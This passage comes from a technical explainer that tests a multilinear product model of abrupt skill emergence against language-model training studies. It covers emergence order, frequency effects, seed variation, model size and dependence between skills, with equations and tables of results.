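Individual tasks looked very different, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. On a task that involved reproducing the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal, an agent's best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps, and only 27 of its 224 submissions made a meaningful improvement. The sigmoid became more accurate as the team averaged over more tasks.

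Separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve, as they did in the parity experiments. If an agent solves each task in one jump, the midpoint of the average curve is the median jump time, and the curve's slope depends on how widely the jump times vary. The average does not show the shape of any single task's curve.

The Seed team proposes a more detailed explanation, in which each task consists of many small parts and completing some of them helps an agent to complete others. If $x$ is the completed share, progress depends on both the completed parts and the remaining ones:

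$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x).$$

This has the same form as the two-factor equation, with $\ln t$ in place of $t$. But the factor $x$ arises here because completed work helps with the rest, while in the product model it arises because two parameters speed up each other's growth.

This formula fits only slightly better than other S-shaped curves. On the 100-point scale, the typical error was 0.390 for the log-time logistic, 0.398 for a curve based on the normal distribution, and 0.402 and 0.404 for two asymmetric curves. A straight line in log time had an error of 0.717, so the averages are clearly S-shaped. But the differences between the S-shaped curves, about a hundredth of a point, are too small to favour one mechanism over another.

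## How well the predictions hold in language models

The multilinear model makes six predictions that researchers can compare with the training of language models:

| Prediction | Verdict | Could a richer product model repair the miss? |
|---|---|---|
| A skill rises abruptly within one run | Holds for simple skills | Little to repair |
| Skills emerge in a fixed order | Holds for mastery, much less for partial mastery | Yes, if each skill has its own difficulty |
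| Learning time is inversely proportional to frequency | Roughly holds, but fails for rare skills | Partly, with weight decay |
| Random starting weights change the timing only a little | Holds for some skills and fails for others | Partly, with three or more factors |
| Learning time doesn't depend on model size | Usually fails | Partly, with several pairs of parameters per skill |
| Skills develop independently | Fails | Only by giving up separate equations |

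The models in these tests are small by the standards of 2026. Most belong to public families with many saved checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. PaLM, from 2022, was about forty times as large. Leading developers generally don't publish checkpoints from their training runs, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on the strongest current models.

### Abrupt growth within one run

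Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. In the copying task, the prompt contained a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. The other tasks were to complete a word seen earlier in the prompt, continue a pattern, and work out which of two people in a sentence should be named next.

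The probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, and transplanting the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. Copying required at least two patterns together, one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy.

Dong tested whether the parts of a skill combine multiplicatively by removing one attention head at a time from Pythia models. In 32 cases, drawn from seven skills and three model sizes, removing a necessary head left a median of 17% of the skill. If the parts simply added together, 50% to 83% should have remained. A pure product would have left nothing, so the result is much closer to multiplication.

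This shows how the parts work together in a trained model, but a product model also requires them to speed up each other's growth. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived such feedback for a simplified attention layer. Only the last of $T$ tokens matters in their task, and each token is a vector with $d$ entries. The layer must learn to attend to that token and also learn the weights that turn it into the right answer. Let $w$ measure progress on the weights and $u$ the extra attention score of the right token. Near the start of training,

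$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c\,(1 + u), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = c\,w, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}\,T}.$$

If $w$ and $u$ both start at zero, the solution is $w = \sinh(ct)$ and $u = \cosh(ct) - 1$. The weights improve first, and then each quantity speeds up the other, as $a$ and $b$ do in the multilinear model.

These quantities can both start at exactly zero, unlike $a$ and $b$. The layer initially spreads its attention evenly, so the right token already receives a share $1/T$, which is enough for the weights to start changing. The plateau's length therefore depends mainly on the context length, not on the size of the starting weights. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that longer contexts lengthened the plateau in small transformers.

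*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* also provides evidence from ordinary text, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on individual tokens in context stayed flat for a stretch before and after its main drop, and sigmoids fitted it well. The paper used sigmoids as a convenient description and didn't claim that the underlying process was logistic.

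The paper's equations differ from the multilinear model in one detail. In the multilinear model, a skill that emerges ten times later also takes ten times as long to rise. In the paper's equations, tokens learned early and late follow the same curve, shifted along the training axis but not stretched, so late tokens would rise faster than the multilinear model predicts for rare skills. This could be because late tokens must wait for prerequisites to be learned, which delays the start of learning without slowing the rise.

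### A fixed order

Liu and colleagues tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks included copying a string, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. The composite tasks chained such operations, for example to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

Emergence here means the first checkpoint at which a model reached 80% accuracy. Skills emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by other simple string operations, while multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late.

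The agreement was much weaker when they measured each task against the model's own best score:

| Definition of emergence | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| 50% of the model's best score on the task | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.50 |

In the multilinear model, both kinds of threshold give the same order because every skill in the model eventually reaches its target scale. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because, when the best score on a task is very low, a weak model can reach half of it without being able to do the task.

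Tasks that never emerge may also raise the correlation. Liu and colleagues placed them all together at the end of the order, so two models that fail at the same tasks get a higher correlation even if they learn the others in different orders. Relative thresholds remove most of this agreement, since a model always reaches a set fraction of its own best score.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill was useful in training, so the shared order is not direct evidence that frequency determines it. Two of their models, Amber and Crystal, trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. Differences in difficulty between skills probably explain part of this similarity. The multilinear model could include these differences by giving each skill its own slowdown constant, but researchers would then have to measure every constant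 separately before predicting the order.

### Learning time and frequency

The predicted relationship between frequency and learning time is easiest to test with invented facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. In the basic experiment each person appeared equally often, so doubling the number of people halved how often each one appeared.

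The model quickly learned which answers were common overall. Its performance then stayed flat until it began to connect facts with individual people. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, as expected if learning time is inversely proportional to frequency.

The next table compares this result with other experiments. The delay is proportional to frequency raised to the listed exponent. In the last three rows, "frequency" means the share of a single context that is relevant, rather than the share of training examples that use a skill.

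| Experiment | What becomes rarer | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Multilinear model | Examples of the skill | −1 |
| Michaud and colleagues, parity | Examples of the skill | −0.81 |
| Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, biographies | Biographies of each person | About −1 |
| Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, simplified attention | The relevant token | −0.99 |
| The same task, transformer with Adam | The relevant token | −0.80 |
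| Recalling one of several pairs, transformer | The relevant pair | −2.25 |

In the recall task, the model sees pairs of tokens and must give the partner of one of the tokens. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so large because the model must learn two attention patterns at the same time. They found that both patterns developed together in a single jump.

Results from real training text are broadly consistent with an inverse relationship between frequency and learning time. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters represent relations such as country and capital. Once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough on average, the models were very likely to represent it in a simple linear form, even early in training. Because the number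 of appearances is frequency multiplied by the amount of training, a relation half as common takes about twice as long to reach a fixed threshold.

Other studies show that frequency matters without testing the exponent. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that OLMo recalled it after 30,000 training steps. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used counts of short word sequences to predict when three Pythia models would learn particular facts, and did so more accurately than by assuming that every fact is learned at the same time. However, *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, found a correlation between task accuracy and the frequency of relevant terms only after 65,000 steps, and mainly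 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

Individual words depart from the model's predictions in a different way. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the embeddings of common words settle sooner than those of rare words, but that each occurrence of a common word changes its embedding less. In the multilinear model under plain gradient descent, an example changes two equally strong skills by the same amount, however common they are. Adam could explain the difference, because it reduces the effect of each example of a skill when such examples are frequent.

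The inverse relationship seems to fail altogether for very rare skills. When Dong trained small models on text mixed with examples of a skill, the skill emerged in all ten runs above a certain concentration of examples and in none of the twelve runs below it. The multilinear model predicts that a lower concentration would only delay the skill's emergence.

Adding weight decay, which constantly pulls parameters towards zero, would give the model such a minimum. If the loss includes an extra term $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, two small equal factors grow at the rate

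$$\frac{1}{a}\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,(pS - \lambda).$$

A skill with a frequency below $\lambda/S$ therefore never develops. At twice that frequency, the plateau is about twice as long as without weight decay, and the skill levels off at half its target scale. At 1.1 times the minimum frequency, the plateau is eleven times as long. Weight decay would also make the delay increase faster than inverse frequency near the minimum, as Gu and colleagues found for biographies close to the limit of a model's capacity. But their threshold depended on model size, which weight decay alone would not explain.

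### Variation between random seeds

The two-factor model predicts little variation between seeds, because the delay depends only logarithmically on the starting strength. Reducing that strength from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the target increases the time to the midpoint by only a third. If $a$ and $b$ start at random values from a normal distribution with variance $S/1000$, the slowest tenth of runs take at least 1.8 times as long as the fastest tenth.

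Some language-model results are consistent with this. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found so little variation between five seeds that they used a single seed for their remaining experiments. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, three runs learned the same tokens at similar times. The slowest of Howe's 30 transformers took only 1.3 times as long as the fastest to learn induction.

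The Pythia results vary more. Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size learned to copy at very different times, and that some of the smaller ones still couldn't copy by the end of training. Part of this variation may come from testing one prompt at a time. In the 410-million-parameter models, different prompts for the same copying task became solvable at different times. The sets of attention heads that mattered most for two prompts overlapped by only 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

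Dong proposes a different explanation, in which a skill appears only when a random event aligns all its missing parts at once. If that event has the same chance of happening at every step, the slowest tenth of runs take at least 22 times as long to learn the skill as the fastest tenth. Measuring how much the learning time varies across many seeds could therefore distinguish a random event from a two-factor product.

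Adding factors to the product model would bring it closer to the more variable results. A tenfold reduction in starting strength makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long with three equal factors and 3.2 times as long with four. Even with extra factors, though, every run in the model would eventually learn the skill.

Zhao and colleagues found differences between seeds that more training time probably wouldn't remove. Besides their arithmetic experiments, they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. New sentences with a different structure showed which rule a model had learned. In one experiment with 80 seeds, most of the six-layer models followed the grammatical rule every time, while some never did.

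A product model can represent this choice if two products compete to fit the same data. Let their strengths be $R_1$ and $R_2$, with loss $\frac{p}{2}(S - R_1 - R_2)^2$. If each product has two equal factors, both strengths grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio never changes. About 59% of random starts then end in a mixture where each product supplies at least a tenth of the output.

With three equal factors, the outcome is much more one-sided. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sizes of the factors behind each rule,

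$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{a_1}\right) = \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{a_2}\right) = -\eta p\,(S - R_1 - R_2),$$

so the difference between $1/a_1$ and $1/a_2$ stays constant. Suppose that $S = 1$ and the factors start at 0.010 for the first rule and 0.009 for the second. By the end of training, the second rule supplies only 0.06% of the output. Small differences between seeds can therefore lead to nearly opposite results, which would produce the two groups that Zhao and colleagues observed. This extension doesn't explain why larger models chose the right rule more often.

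### Learning time and model size

In the multilinear model, a larger model learns additional skills but doesn't learn any of them sooner. In Pythia, however, Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired all four kinds of skill earlier on average. Larger models also acquired skills more reliably. All ten seeds learned to copy at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but not all of them did at the smallest sizes.

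Model size affects some skills more than others. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues compared models with 44 million to 400 million parameters and found that the plateau's length depended more on the training data than on model size. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports that models of different sizes learned facts at more similar points when matched by loss on new text than by training step. Du and colleagues also found that pretraining loss predicted test scores across model sizes.

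The product model can reproduce some of this effect if a larger model has more pairs of parameters for the same skill. With $m$ balanced pairs,

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i b_i, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = 2\eta p\,R\,(S - R).$$

The skill still follows a logistic curve, but it starts from the combined strength of all the pairs. If each pair starts at a thousandth of the target, the curve reaches its midpoint in a third less time with ten pairs than with one.

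More pairs also average out the randomness at the start. With the same random starting weights as before, the ratio between the slowest and fastest tenths of runs falls from 1.8 to about 1.25. This would explain why larger models learn both earlier and more reliably.

The speedup depends on how developers choose the starting weights. Many common methods make each weight smaller as the network gets wider. If the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, the combined starting strength stays about the same. Skills then emerge at more consistent times, but hardly any earlier.

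Larger models may also be more likely to contain an attention head that starts close to a useful pattern. When Baherwani and colleagues trained models on a parity task, adding heads consistently reduced the final loss, and even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned quickly. They suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern. Edelman and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the advantage of wide parity networks.

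### Dependence between skills

The multilinear model treats composite tasks as separate skills that develop independently of their parts. But Liu and colleagues found that in 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in 3 it came before both. If the order of the three tasks were random and there were no ties, the composite would come last in only about 25 cases.

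This pattern alone doesn't prove that learning the parts helps the model learn the composite, because a score that requires every part to succeed rises late anyway. Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from those of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions were considerably less accurate when based only on simple tasks, which suggests that composite tasks share something beyond their individual parts.

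The biography experiments provide stronger evidence that skills affect one another. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, up to a point. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues explain that frequent biographies help the model build attention patterns that it can then use for everyone. Supplying finished attention patterns from the start removed the plateau. In the multilinear model, by contrast, common facts can't help the model learn rare ones.

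Learning can also damage existing skills. When the same researchers trained a finished model on facts about new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the damage was probably in the feedforward layers, where these models store most of their facts.

Facts can disappear during ordinary training too. *LensLapse* (2026), which describes a tool for viewing predictions at different checkpoints, reports that a Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked "Paris" first for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands at step 32,000, but third by the end of training. In the multilinear model, by contrast, a positive skill strength below the target never decreases. The copying and pattern skills in Baherwani and colleagues' tests did persist after they emerged, so forgetting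 may mainly affect stored facts.

Training can also make a missing skill harder to learn later. Dong first trained small models without examples of a skill and then added the examples. The longer the first stage lasted, the longer the models took to learn the skill, and if it lasted long enough, they never learned it. Resetting the query and key weights made learning possible again in all six trials, while resetting the value weights worked in none. In the multilinear model, parameters for an absent skill don't change, so delaying the examples wouldn't affect how long the skill then takes to learn.

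*LMEnt* (2025) reports that a language model learned the largest share of newly introduced facts in the last part of its training, when the learning rate was lowest. This differs from the multilinear model, in which a lower learning rate slows learning. Earlier training may have given the language model knowledge or attention patterns that made new facts easier to learn.

A product model can represent prerequisites by making one skill's strength a factor in another's. Suppose the first skill has strength $R_1 = ab$ and the second has strength $R_2 = R_1cd$. While $R_1$ is small, $c$ and $d$ receive almost no gradient, so the second skill's main plateau begins only after the first skill starts to grow quickly. With the settings of the earlier worked example and $cd$ also starting at 0.001, the first skill reaches half strength at step 691 and the second at about step 1,380.

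Dong's experiments with artificial tasks support the idea that only the parts a model hasn't yet learned delay a skill. A skill with five parts, two of them already learned, took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to learn as a skill with three unlearned parts. A product behaves similarly, because factors that have already grown no longer slow the growth of the others.

This nested model requires the first skill for the second, so it can't explain the composite tasks that emerged before their parts. Adding a direct route to the second skill, as in $R_2 = R_1cd + ef$, would allow either order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* found that parity networks could learn in either order, depending on how often each task appeared.

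Modeling forgetting requires a larger change to the multilinear model, because different skills must require conflicting changes to the same parameters. Each skill's learning curve then depends on what else the model is learning at the same time. Researchers could still simulate such a model, but it would not have the separate equations for each skill that make the multilinear model exactly solvable.
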